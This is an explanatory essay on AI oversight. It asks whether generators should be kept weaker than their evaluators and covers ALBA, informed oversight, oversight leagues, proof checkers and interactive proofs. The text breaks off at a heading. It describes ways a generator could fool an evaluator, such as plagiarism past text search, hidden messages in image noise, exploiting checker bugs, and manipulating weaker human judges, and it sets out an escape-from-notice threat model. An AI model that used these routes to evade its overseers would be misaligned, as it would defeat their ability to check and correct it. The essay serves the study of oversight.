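# Limiting the capability of AI generators relative to their evaluators

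## Generators, evaluators and the proposal to keep the generator weaker

Many AI systems pair a generator with an evaluator. The generator produces open-ended output such as text, code, plans or actions, and the evaluator scores, accepts or rejects it. Judges, critics, verifiers, guardrails and reward models are all evaluators. One proposal is to keep the generator weaker than the evaluator, because the generator is harder to bound. The proposal has no founding text and draws on several lines of work. A good deal of serious research favours the opposite arrangement, in which a weak but trusted evaluator oversees a strong generator.

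In software repair, for example, one language model reads a bug report and writes a patch, a change to the program's source code meant to fix the bug. A second model reviews the patch, and only patches it accepts enter the program. *EviRepair* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for security flaws. Its reviewing agent sees the diagnosis of the flaw, a completed table of checks and the patch, but not the writing agent's reasoning, so that its judgement stays independent. It approves the patch only if every check came out as expected and the patch fixes the root cause of the flaw while preserving the program's legitimate behaviour. Otherwise it reports what failed and the writing agent tries again, until the reviewer approves a patch or the budget runs out.

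One model could in principle both generate work and evaluate it. In an engineering post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why it separated the two jobs. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre, and tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. The separate evaluator was still a language model that tended to favour machine-written work, and it needed several rounds of tuning before its grades looked reasonable.

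### Open-ended output, narrow verdict

A model asked to fix a bug could write more patches than anyone can list, and most of them would never occur to the person who asked. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, call the set of correct outputs for a prompt its generation space. Some factual questions have only one correct output, while an open request can have infinitely many. "Write a Python program" has a larger generation space than a request for a program that converts one named file format to another. A model also has its own generation space for each prompt, which contains everything it could produce, including wrong answers. An observer sees only the outputs the model happens to produce, so a guarantee about a generator must also cover outputs that no one has seen.

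The evaluator outputs a score or a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generator as a function from problems to solutions, and the evaluator as a function from a problem and a solution to 0 or 1. Where the evaluator gives a score instead, a threshold turns it into a verdict. In Anthropic's coding system, every criterion has a hard threshold, and work that falls below any of them fails.

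"Narrow" here describes only the evaluator's output, a one-bit verdict. Its input is the generator's patch, so it is as open-ended as the generator's output. The evaluator can be a very capable model, and it need not be narrow in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses "narrow AI" for systems that perform one specific task or a few very similar ones. Lu and colleagues use the same general-purpose language models in both roles. Whether a small specialised model would do as well as the evaluator is a separate question.

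### The proposal and its rival

A component's capability is what it can accomplish, measured on tasks. General capability is competence across many unrelated kinds of task, including ones nobody trained or tested it for. The proposal is to keep the generator less capable than the evaluator, so that the generator cannot produce a bad output that the evaluator fails to recognise. In the example, the reviewer should be able to catch every broken or harmful patch that the writer could produce.

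The proposal requires the evaluator to be able to recognise every bad output the generator can produce. A higher average test score does not guarantee this. An evaluator might beat the generator on nearly every programming benchmark and still fail to recognise timing leaks, where the time a program takes to respond reveals a secret, and even a mediocre generator can introduce one by accident. The evaluator therefore has to be stronger in the skills the task requires, and has to catch clumsy errors as well as clever ones. The proposal is most persuasive for clever errors, because hiding a flaw in a patch that looks sound takes skill, and a generator without that skill could do it only by luck.

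A designer can make the evaluator more capable than the generator by improving the evaluator or by putting a capability cap, a deliberate upper limit, on the generator. The proposal uses the cap, on the grounds that an overseer has to understand whatever it oversees. The obvious drawback is that a capped patch writer fixes fewer bugs.

The rival arrangement has a small, trusted evaluator oversee a stronger generator. Much of the work on it is called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The arrangement is attractive because a stronger generator is more useful, and because checking a piece of work may take less ability than producing it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between two players of unequal capability, where the probability of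 success depends on the capabilities of both. In these terms, the two arrangements are positions on one scale, the capability gap, which favours the evaluator at one end and the generator at the other. The main question is how the chance of catching a bad output changes along that scale. The evidence for each arrangement is set out below.

### What a cap can limit

"Weaker" can mean several things in practice, and a cap on one of them may leave the others untouched.

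Capacity, meaning the resources behind capability, is the easiest to count. It includes parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and computing time. Capacity and capability can differ. A developer might restrict the patch writer to a small model but give it far more time to work on each bug. This is a form of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls inference-time scaling, which improves capability through extra computation while the model runs. A cap on parameters alone would not account for this change.

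A cap can also limit what a generator knows. Even a large model may lack particular facts, and in patch writing some of the most useful facts to withhold are about the evaluator. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, separate the checks that a repair system sees during its search from the evidence that assessors hold back until the search is over. Once a test result has influenced the choice of patch, that test no longer counts as unseen evidence. A generator that has never seen the held-back tests cannot tailor a patch to them. But even when the tests are hidden, if one model wrote both the patch and the tests, a single misreading of the bug report can make both wrong.

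The amount of search also matters, meaning how many drafts the generator produces and how many rounds of revision it gets. Each extra bad draft gives the evaluator another chance to make a mistake, even if neither component's capability changes. For example, if a reviewer misses one bad patch in a hundred and its misses are independent, it will let through at least one of a hundred bad patches about 63% of the time.

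Limits on authority to act are different in kind, because they reduce the damage from bad proposals the evaluator misses but don't help it recognise them. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, splits an agent into a planner that proposes actions, a verifier that checks them, and an execution gateway that carries out those that pass. In the chapter's example, an agent manages the power systems of a vehicle fleet. It may read sensor data and run simulations, but it may change a vehicle's settings only in reversible ways and within fixed limits. Limits on authority should also cover access to the evaluator. Wu and colleagues describe a test set-up for the programming language PHP in which the patched interpreter took part in judging its own tests.

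### Proxy scores, true quality and two kinds of error

An output's proxy score is the evaluator's rating of it, and its true quality is how good it really is. Wu and colleagues make this distinction for patches. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes a specified set of tests, and correct if the patched program does what its users need under all the conditions in which it has to work. Any finite set of tests covers only some of those conditions. For example, suppose a calendar function crashes on 29 February, and a patch makes it return a fixed answer for that date. The patch passes the test for the crash, but the answer may still be wrong.

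The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of security-repair tasks, notes that a lenient verifier rewards incomplete repairs, while a strict one penalises correct repairs that differ from the reference fix. Either rate means little without the other, since an evaluator that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Adding tests does not always improve an evaluator. If the same patches must pass every test, as Wu and colleagues point out, more tests can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged, and whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the new tests are correct.

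Whether false rejection or false acceptance is worse depends on the use. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) addresses scientific problems where valid solutions are rare and valuable, so it first sets a low rate of false rejection and then filters out as many invalid candidates as it can. A designer worried about dangerous output would instead start by limiting false acceptance.

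The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts, not the share of accepted outputs that are bad. A weaker generator can raise the second figure even if the first stays the same. In an invented example, a strong writer gets 60 patches in 100 right, and the reviewer has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 20%. The reviewer accepts 48 good patches and 4 bad ones, so about 8% of what enters the program is bad. If a weaker writer gets only 20 right and the reviewer's error rates don't change, the reviewer accepts 16 good patches and 8 bad ones, so a third of what enters the program is bad. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. By that measure, the weaker writer benefits more from review, by 47 percentage points against 32, but still ends up with the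 worse program.

The false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2% to bring the share of bad patches among those accepted from the weak writer back to 8%. If the goal is to reduce that share, a cap therefore helps only when the weaker generator's errors are much easier to spot. A supporter of the cap can reply that the share is the wrong measure, because four subtle security holes may do more harm than eight ordinary bugs.

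### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

An evaluator can also choose among outputs. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n outputs for the same task, the evaluator scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 64, the writer drafts 64 patches and only the one the reviewer scores highest goes forward. The generator is unchanged, but the system as a whole behaves like a different generator, one that tends to produce outputs the evaluator rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

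KL divergence measures how far such a process has moved the system from its starting distribution, which is the unaided generator's distribution of outputs. For each output drawn from the changed system, the calculation divides its current probability by its probability at the start and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero if the distribution has not changed.

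For best-of-n selection the standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and a short argument produces it. Give each output a rank u, the share of the generator's draws that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it crowds towards 1, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under the new density ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. At n = 64 it comes to 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The typical selected patch is then some 24 times as probable as it was before selection. The figure grows slowly: once n is large, each doubling of the number of drafts adds only about 0.7 nats.

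Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be much smaller. In their simplest case, the generator has two equally likely outputs, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however many draws the system makes. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to draw the same output twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long patches but not for one-line fixes.

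*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses KL divergence to track how much a system has been optimized against its evaluator, but warns against using it to compare different methods. A change unrelated to the score, such as a new habit in naming variables, increases the divergence without raising the score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little divergence.

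## Why the evaluator might have to be more capable than the generator

The case for a stronger evaluator starts with reinforcement learning, in which a generator tries out actions, an evaluator scores the results, and developers adjust the generator so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The literature calls the generator an agent and the evaluator an overseer. Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning changes the generator, so if the evaluator mistakenly gives a bad action a high score, the generator can learn to repeat it.

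### Adequate oversight

Nobody knows how to write down human goals as a formula, so one idea is to train an agent to take the actions a human would rate highly. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) credits this idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and says it assumes that a smarter agent, given time to think, can adequately oversee a simpler one. Christiano's argument for making the overseer smarter than the agent compares two estimates of the same quantity.

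Let f(a) be the true quality of an action a. Neither the overseer nor the agent knows it exactly. The agent's reward is the overseer's best estimate, E⁰[f(a)], while the agent's own best estimate is E¹[f(a)]. Training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest reward, and the hope is that this action also has the highest E¹[f(a)].

The agent cannot see its score in advance, so in effect it picks the action with the highest E¹[E⁰[f(a)]], its expectation of the overseer's estimate. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and both reason well, then

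E¹[E⁰[f(a)]] = E¹[f(a)]

because an agent that expected a better-informed overseer to rate an action higher would already have raised its own estimate. Chasing the reward then amounts to doing the job as well as the agent can. If the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, the two sides can differ, and the reward favours whatever the overseer wrongly likes.

Suppose a patch writer can submit either of two patches. The writer and the reviewer both rate the plain one 7 out of 10. The reviewer gives the more elegant one a 9, but the writer has information that it corrupts data when two users save at once, which makes it worth a 2. Training on the reviewer's scores teaches the writer to submit the elegant patch. A reviewer with the same information would have given the elegant patch a 2, and training would have favored the plain one.

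The overseer doesn't have to be right about everything. If neither party knows about the corrupted data, the writer's faulty patch is an honest mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same allowance. Under its principle of "informed oversight", overseers can rule out misalignment if they know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorse that output. The principle does not cover harmful side effects that the system did not know about.

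An overseer that knew less than the agent might do little damage if its mistakes were random, but training steers the agent towards them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Taylor and colleagues give a simpler example in which one system learns to imitate human answers by fooling a second system that tries to tell its answers from human ones. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the first learns only to write grammatically.

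### ALBA: strengthen the overseer first, then the agent

A well-informed overseer also limits what the agent can achieve. If a person's forecasts of long-term consequences determine the reward, the agent isn't rewarded for forecasting them more accurately than that person. To raise this limit without letting the agent become more capable than its overseer, a developer has to improve the overseer too.

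Christiano (2017) outlines his ALBA scheme for reinforcement learners in *Scalable AI control*. A parameter c limits the learner's capability, so the developer decides how capable it may become at each stage.

1. A human expert trains a weak agent with c set low. The expert can demonstrate the task, score the agent's attempts, or let the agent infer the expert's goals from the expert's behaviour.
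2. The expert and the agent work together and think for longer, to reach better decisions than either would alone. The pair is now an "amplified" overseer.
3. The developer raises c, and the amplified overseer trains a more capable agent.
4. That agent joins the overseer, and the cycle repeats.

The order of the second and third steps keeps the overseer more capable than the agent it evaluates. Hypothetically, an agent might answer any question in one second, and a person might ask it a thousand sub-questions in an afternoon. With that help, the person should be able to judge a single one-second answer, even from an agent somewhat better than the one they are consulting.

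ALBA's capability cap is therefore temporary. Christiano wants the safe version of a system to be nearly as efficient as the unsafe one, because otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on safety. ALBA depends on amplification, which Christiano lists among the unsolved problems. A human working with the agent, given extra time, must outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned, which roughly means still trying to do what people want.

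Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubts that this will happen. Extra thinking time may stop helping. For example, a Go-playing network might play somewhat better when it runs for longer but then stop improving, and amplifying it would not produce an ever-better player. A system made of well-meaning agents is also not automatically well-meaning. Yudkowsky imagines agents that each exist for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and asks how a chain of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they managed it only by following rules none of them understood, their good intentions would not influence what the whole system was doing.

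In replies printed alongside, Christiano accepts that these are legitimate difficulties. Amplification can do no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers that way. He thinks the dispute is about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and wants to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* notes that ALBA applies to systems that work through learning and not to those that rely on logic or search, so its scope is narrower than that of the general argument.

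If amplification stalls, the agent's capability, c, has to stay where it is. If a developer raises it anyway, a capable agent will be working for the approval of a weaker overseer. Yudkowsky expects that a system much smarter than its human judges, trained to make them report high approval, would learn to manipulate them.

### Oversight leagues

The oversight league, a training scheme from 2022, takes the same worry further and replaces the human overseer with an automated one. It starts from five assumptions:

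- Nobody will manage to define human values exactly before AI transforms society, so an approximate evaluator will have to do.
- Capability forms a single ordering. An agent above some level can game any fixed evaluator, and an agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually game that one too.
- People cannot improve fast enough to keep up as evaluators.
- An evaluator can be slightly ahead of an agent and still leave the agent able to learn from the contest, though the workable range is small.
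- There is a point of no return. Even a minor lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent can use it to escape notice and make its advantage permanent.

The argument depends mostly on the single ordering and the point of no return. Together they imply that the evaluator must never fall behind the agent, even briefly, so it has to keep learning for as long as the agent does.

The league is modeled on AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game StarCraft II by playing against a league of its own variants. The agent and evaluator each train against the latest version of the other and a mixture of its past versions, so that neither forgets what it learned earlier. Only the evaluator gets extra training signals, which are meant to keep it ahead of the agent. It trains against simulated future versions of the agent and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly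 to cause the largest possible error.

Another signal, "contrastive dreaming", deliberately over-optimises inputs against the evaluator. A search looks for the input that the evaluator rates most highly, with large changes allowed, and the evaluator then learns to treat the result as bad. Similarly, altering a picture to maximise an image classifier's confidence that it shows a dog produces an image that looks nothing like a real dog, which makes it a useful counterexample.

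The league limits the generator's capability only relative to the evaluator's. The generator is supposed to stay a little behind, but the league sets no limit on the evaluator, and so no absolute limit on the generator. Each improvement in the evaluator eventually gives the generator more to learn from. The league therefore doesn't address worries about what a very capable generator could do outside the evaluator's view.

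The design also has no experimental results. The claim that a small lead can work rests on generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator and a detector of fakes train together. These work, but they are notoriously hard to train. The point of no return seems doubtful for many present uses. If a patch writer gets ahead of its reviewer for a few rounds of training, its developers can usually go back to an earlier version of the writer. They lose that option only if the writer can hide the problem from them as well as from the reviewer, which takes much more than an occasional undetected bug.

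### How a less capable generator can still cheat

Even an overseer that is more capable than the agent may lack information that the agent has. Taylor and colleagues describe a system trained to write original novels. Even if the system is much less intelligent than its human judge by most measures, it could copy a little-known book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The judge would notice the copying at once with both books side by side, but does not know which book to look for. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem.

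*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a cleaner version using SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit string. The function is quick to compute, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover the input from the output. Suppose the task is to produce a string y that equals SHA-256 of 111x, meaning three ones followed by some 128-bit string x. The generator picks an x, puts 111 in front, runs the function once and submits the result. To the evaluator, y looks like any other 256-bit string.

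More computing power barely helps, because an evaluator that could try a trillion values of x would cover only about one in 3 × 10²⁶ of the possibilities. The generator can therefore submit a random string and get the same reward as for honest work. In the earlier equation, the agent's estimate of f(y) is close to 0 or 1 depending on what it did, while the overseer's estimate is the same in both cases. The overseer may be far more capable in general, but it is not better informed about this output.

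This version is easy to fix because the generator can also provide x, and the evaluator can then run the function once and compare the results. The problem is harder if the evaluator wants strings that do *not* come from the function. The honest method is to pick 256 bits at random. A cheating generator can instead run the function on some 111x and submit the result, and an honest generator has no short proof that it didn't do this. A commenter on the Arbital entry says that in this reversed task a short proof can show that an output is bad but not that it is good, so the overseer needs a way to draw out the arguments against an output.

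The reversed task resembles a practical worry about hidden messages. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that draws pictures of cats and may be hiding encrypted messages in the finest details of the image, where an ordinary picture would have random noise. Even an inspector more intelligent than the system cannot tell the messages from noise without the decryption key. Yudkowsky's example is a program that passes every test of whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

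In these cases, the evaluator fails to discourage cheating. In the novel-writing case it even encourages cheating, because copying a good book is easier than writing one and earns a high score. How much harm this does depends on whether cheating makes the task easier, which it often does in ordinary work.

### Access to the generator's reasoning

All these tricks would fail if the overseer could see how the generator produced the output. A record of the generator's computation would show a call to SHA-256, or the text of the copied novel. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano describes informed oversight as a smarter agent overseeing a weaker one with insight into the weaker agent's thinking. He suggests that the weaker agent could share its parameters with a second model that generates explanations.

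As Arbital points out, the overseer then has to understand something about how the particular agent works internally. Another approach asks the agent to produce a report along with its action. The novelist, for instance, would list the works its story draws on. Taylor and colleagues attribute the suggestion to Christiano and find two difficulties. First, nobody knows what form of report would be open-ended enough to reveal an offence the designers never thought of. Second, the training has to reward an informative report even when it lowers the action's score, as a confession of plagiarism would. If developers simply add the reward for the report to the reward for the action, the agent may start choosing actions because they leave a lot to report.

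A written account of the agent's reasoning may also leave out part of what the agent "knows". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes in this knowledge the heuristics that training built into the system, even ones that the system can neither explain nor predict. These matter because training can reinforce heuristics that exploit a weakness in the overseer, even if the agent never looked for one. For example, if a certain way of commenting code happens to make the overseer more lenient, training will reinforce that habit, and the agent's reasoning will contain nothing about deceiving anyone. An overseer that reads only the reasoning would miss the habit, but one that could also inspect the training history, and see which habits the rewards had strengthened, would have a better chance of catching it.

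Giving the reviewer access to the writer's reasoning also has a drawback, because an argument that misled the writer could mislead the reviewer too. EviRepair withholds the writer's reasoning to keep its reviewer independent. Informed oversight requires sharing that reasoning, and it seems best suited to cases where the worry is concealment rather than honest error.

### What "better informed" would mean

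In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later tried to define precisely when one party is better informed than another. He argues that an overseer can't have more accurate beliefs than the agent about every quantity, because even learning a true fact will make some beliefs less accurate. For example, a reviewer who learns that a faulty patch has passed one more test will become more confident that the patch works.

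The replacement definition is about trust. Take an outside observer with expectations E. For this observer, the overseer's beliefs E⁰ dominate the agent's beliefs E¹ if, for every bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ(E⁰, E¹)] = E[E⁰[X] | Φ(E⁰, E¹)]

where Φ stands for any simple enough fact about the two sets of beliefs. For example, suppose the observer learns that the overseer puts the quality of a patch at about 3 and the agent puts it at about 8. If the overseer dominates, the observer should expect about 3, and knowing the agent's figure should make no difference. Whatever the agent has picked up, the overseer must already have taken it into account.

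This standard is very demanding, and whether it is met depends on who is judging. A company's engineers may trust their evaluator over their generator in this sense when a user with different information does not. Meeting the standard also gives a reason for confidence, not a guarantee. If someone searches through very many agents, one of them may well trick the overseer, so the overseer has to dominate the whole process, including the search. Reinforcement learning is such a search, which again raises the problem of training finding a weakness that no agent looked for.

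However, the essay focuses mainly on overseers that are only slightly more powerful than the system they oversee. In practical versions, the overseer may use that system's own computation as a hint, and much of its advantage would then come from access to that computation.

### When overseer and agent share a blind spot

Another objection to ALBA is that it would fail even if the overseer were more capable than the agent at every step. Suppose that a reward function r matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people thought to test. A human uses r to train a weak agent, an amplified version of that agent trains the next, and so on, with each agent faithfully passing on r. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to push the world into untested circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness. Its overseer approves because its own goal is also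 r.

Only capacity changed in this story, and no agent changed its goals or tricked its overseer. According to the objection, it therefore makes no sense to call an agent "aligned" without saying at what capacity, so it also makes no sense to speak of increasing an agent's capacity while keeping it aligned.

The defence of ALBA relies on a different meaning of "aligned". In this sense, an aligned agent tries its best to do what people want, which it can do without a complete theory of their wishes. If an agent gives its successor the goal r when people can plainly see that maximising r would harm them, it has already failed to do its best for them. An agent that is "aligned at capacity c" must also be aligned on every input it might meet, not just everyday ones.

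This seems a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but it depends heavily on the word "plainly". The harm in r may become visible only after the damage begins, and by then people's own values may have shifted. The defence treats bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a separate problem of making machine learning reliable, which would arise even if the reward were correct. That may be the right way to divide up the research, but it still means that a capability gap gives no protection against a mistake the evaluator and generator share.

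### Whether capability has a single ordering

The oversight league requires capability to form a single ordering, and a commenter on the proposal gave a counterexample. In it, an agent A can game a very strong evaluator. A very weak evaluator follows one rule, which is to reject anything from an agent whose source code is identical to A's. Almost every other agent can game this weak evaluator, so it ranks near the bottom, but A can't.

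Nobody would rely on this in practice, since changing one line of A's code would defeat it. But it shows that whether an agent can game an evaluator depends on the particular pair, so ranking each of them separately can give the wrong answer. The league's proposal acknowledges a more ordinary worry, that an evaluator can be ahead overall but behind in one skill, as in the example of timing leaks. Such gaps will be rare if general intelligence raises all skills together, but if skills are more specialised, keeping the evaluator ahead in every one will be very difficult. How well a single capability figure predicts oversight in practice has to be measured, and Engels's oversight games are an attempt to do so.

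So it is not clearly necessary for the evaluator to be more capable than the generator. In the first string task, an evaluator far weaker than the generator could check y, provided that the generator hands over x. Greater capability is also not sufficient, since a much stronger evaluator can fail the reversed task. The original equation requires the overseer to have the agent's information about the action in question, not to be more capable in general. A more capable overseer is more likely to have that information or to work it out, which is a good reason to prefer one when nothing better is available.

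An exchange in the comments on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* shows how hard it is to say what justifies trust, even in a simple case. Christiano imagines using a toaster whose engineer is less capable than he is in every respect. He watched the engineer design and build it, to rule out tricks, and then checked that it toasts. The reply was that people trust toasters mostly because long experience has shown them to be harmless. A new generator has no such record, so its overseers have to rely more on understanding it and watching it work. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano still lists the general question as open: if an agent maximises someone's evaluation of its work, what must be true of the evaluator for the outcome to be good?

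## When checking takes less ability than making

The string x in the first SHA-256 task is a certificate, meaning extra material that comes with an answer and lets a weaker party confirm it. How much a weak evaluator can check depends on which claims have certificates and on what it can do about claims that don't.

### Certificates and 3-SAT

Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a Sudoku solution takes seconds to check but can take far longer to find. The textbook example of this contrast is a logic problem called 3-SAT. A formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true, y is false, or z is true", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause.

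The assignment is the certificate. An evaluator checks it by looking up three values per clause, so a thousand clauses take at most three thousand look-ups. Finding a satisfying assignment is much harder. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Clever algorithms avoid trying them all, but until recently the best known worst-case running time for n variables still grew like 1.307ⁿ, which is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 variables and about 14 times as many for 110.

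Many researchers assumed that growth of this kind was unavoidable. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026 AI refuted it. According to the blog post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

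2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion separately, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation.

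The factor shrinks extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with this running time is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer. The result also doesn't give faster methods for some other problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

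The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in late November 2026, but most computer scientists expect the answer to be no (P ≠ NP). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in that answer from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, as he explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

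The refutation shrinks the gap that theorists had assumed between finding and checking, but it doesn't make checking harder or less reliable. An assignment that satisfies every clause is a valid solution, however easily the generator found it. Even if there were a practical method of solving every such problem, certificates would remain sound. There would be much less reason to want a strong generator, though, because anyone able to check an answer could also find one.

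### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, and it can cover infinitely many cases at once. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, represents a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. A program called the kernel works through the expression by fixed rules and accepts it only if its type matches the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component that has to check every proof. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and it applies the same rules whether a student or a language model wrote the proof.

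A checker can be far less capable than the generator whose work it checks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Anthropic's models had written as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, an independently written proof checker, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

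No kernel can verify that the formal statement means what people wanted it to mean. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a patched sorting function works, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof that it does.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats the meaning of the statement and the validity of the proof as separate questions. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Szeider checked OpenAI's refutation in a similar way and found that the Lean statement was correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. People still have to use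 their judgement, but only on a short statement and its definitions, not on 17 million lines. Those definitions already existed for the Riemann hypothesis, but somebody usually has to write them for a patch to an ordinary program, and may get them wrong as the developer did with the sorting function.

The kernel is also software, and a capable generator might exploit its bugs. Past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use the remaining weaknesses to prove something false. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent attempt this unless someone asked it to, but AI models found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers, 36 at Breitner's count, and by building checkers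 that come with their own correctness proofs. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each of them. When the Riemann proof appeared, Aaronson noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been retracted. This contrast is encouraging, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

In formal proof, the generator has to do most of the work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short, elegant proof in which one step is that a computer can combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time. The step is so obvious that an earlier write-up left it out, yet it is very complicated to formalise. Teams of volunteers used to fill in such details over long projects. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that by September 2026 people could have AI write the Lean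 code. Where formal proof is possible, limiting the generator's capability may make oversight worse, because a weaker generator is less able to produce a proof for the evaluator to check.

### Interactive proofs

An evaluator can sometimes confirm a claim by questioning the generator, even when there is no short certificate to check. Suppose an evaluator who cannot tell red from green holds two balls that a generator says differ in colour. The evaluator hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the balls look identical to the generator, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the evaluator can therefore be confident that the balls differ, even though it cannot see the difference itself.

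Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed around 1990 that questioning can also confirm that a 3-SAT formula has *no* satisfying assignment. A satisfiable formula has an assignment to show for it, but there is no known certificate of similar length for an unsatisfiable one. The evaluator first turns the formula into a polynomial g, writing true as 1 and false as 0, so that g equals 1 at each satisfying assignment and 0 at every other assignment. The generator claims that g adds up to zero over all 2ⁿ assignments. That sum is far too long for the evaluator, which instead tests the claim one variable at a time, in arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ:

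1. The generator sends a polynomial s in one variable, which should be g summed over all the variables except the first.
2. The evaluator checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number r and asks the generator to justify the value s(r).
3. The two repeat this for the next variable, with the first one fixed at r, until every variable has a random value. The evaluator then works out g at that single point and compares.

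If the claimed total is false, the generator must send a false s to pass the check in the second step. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false s almost certainly gives a false value at a random r. The generator must then justify that value in the next round. This repeats until the evaluator computes g itself and catches the error.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A weak evaluator can therefore check a wide range of claims by a generator with unlimited computing power. But the method needs the claim in exact algebraic form, and the generator may need a huge amount of computation to answer honestly. Real generators have limited computing power, and most questions people want to ask them, such as whether a patch is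 safe to install, don't come in algebraic form.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

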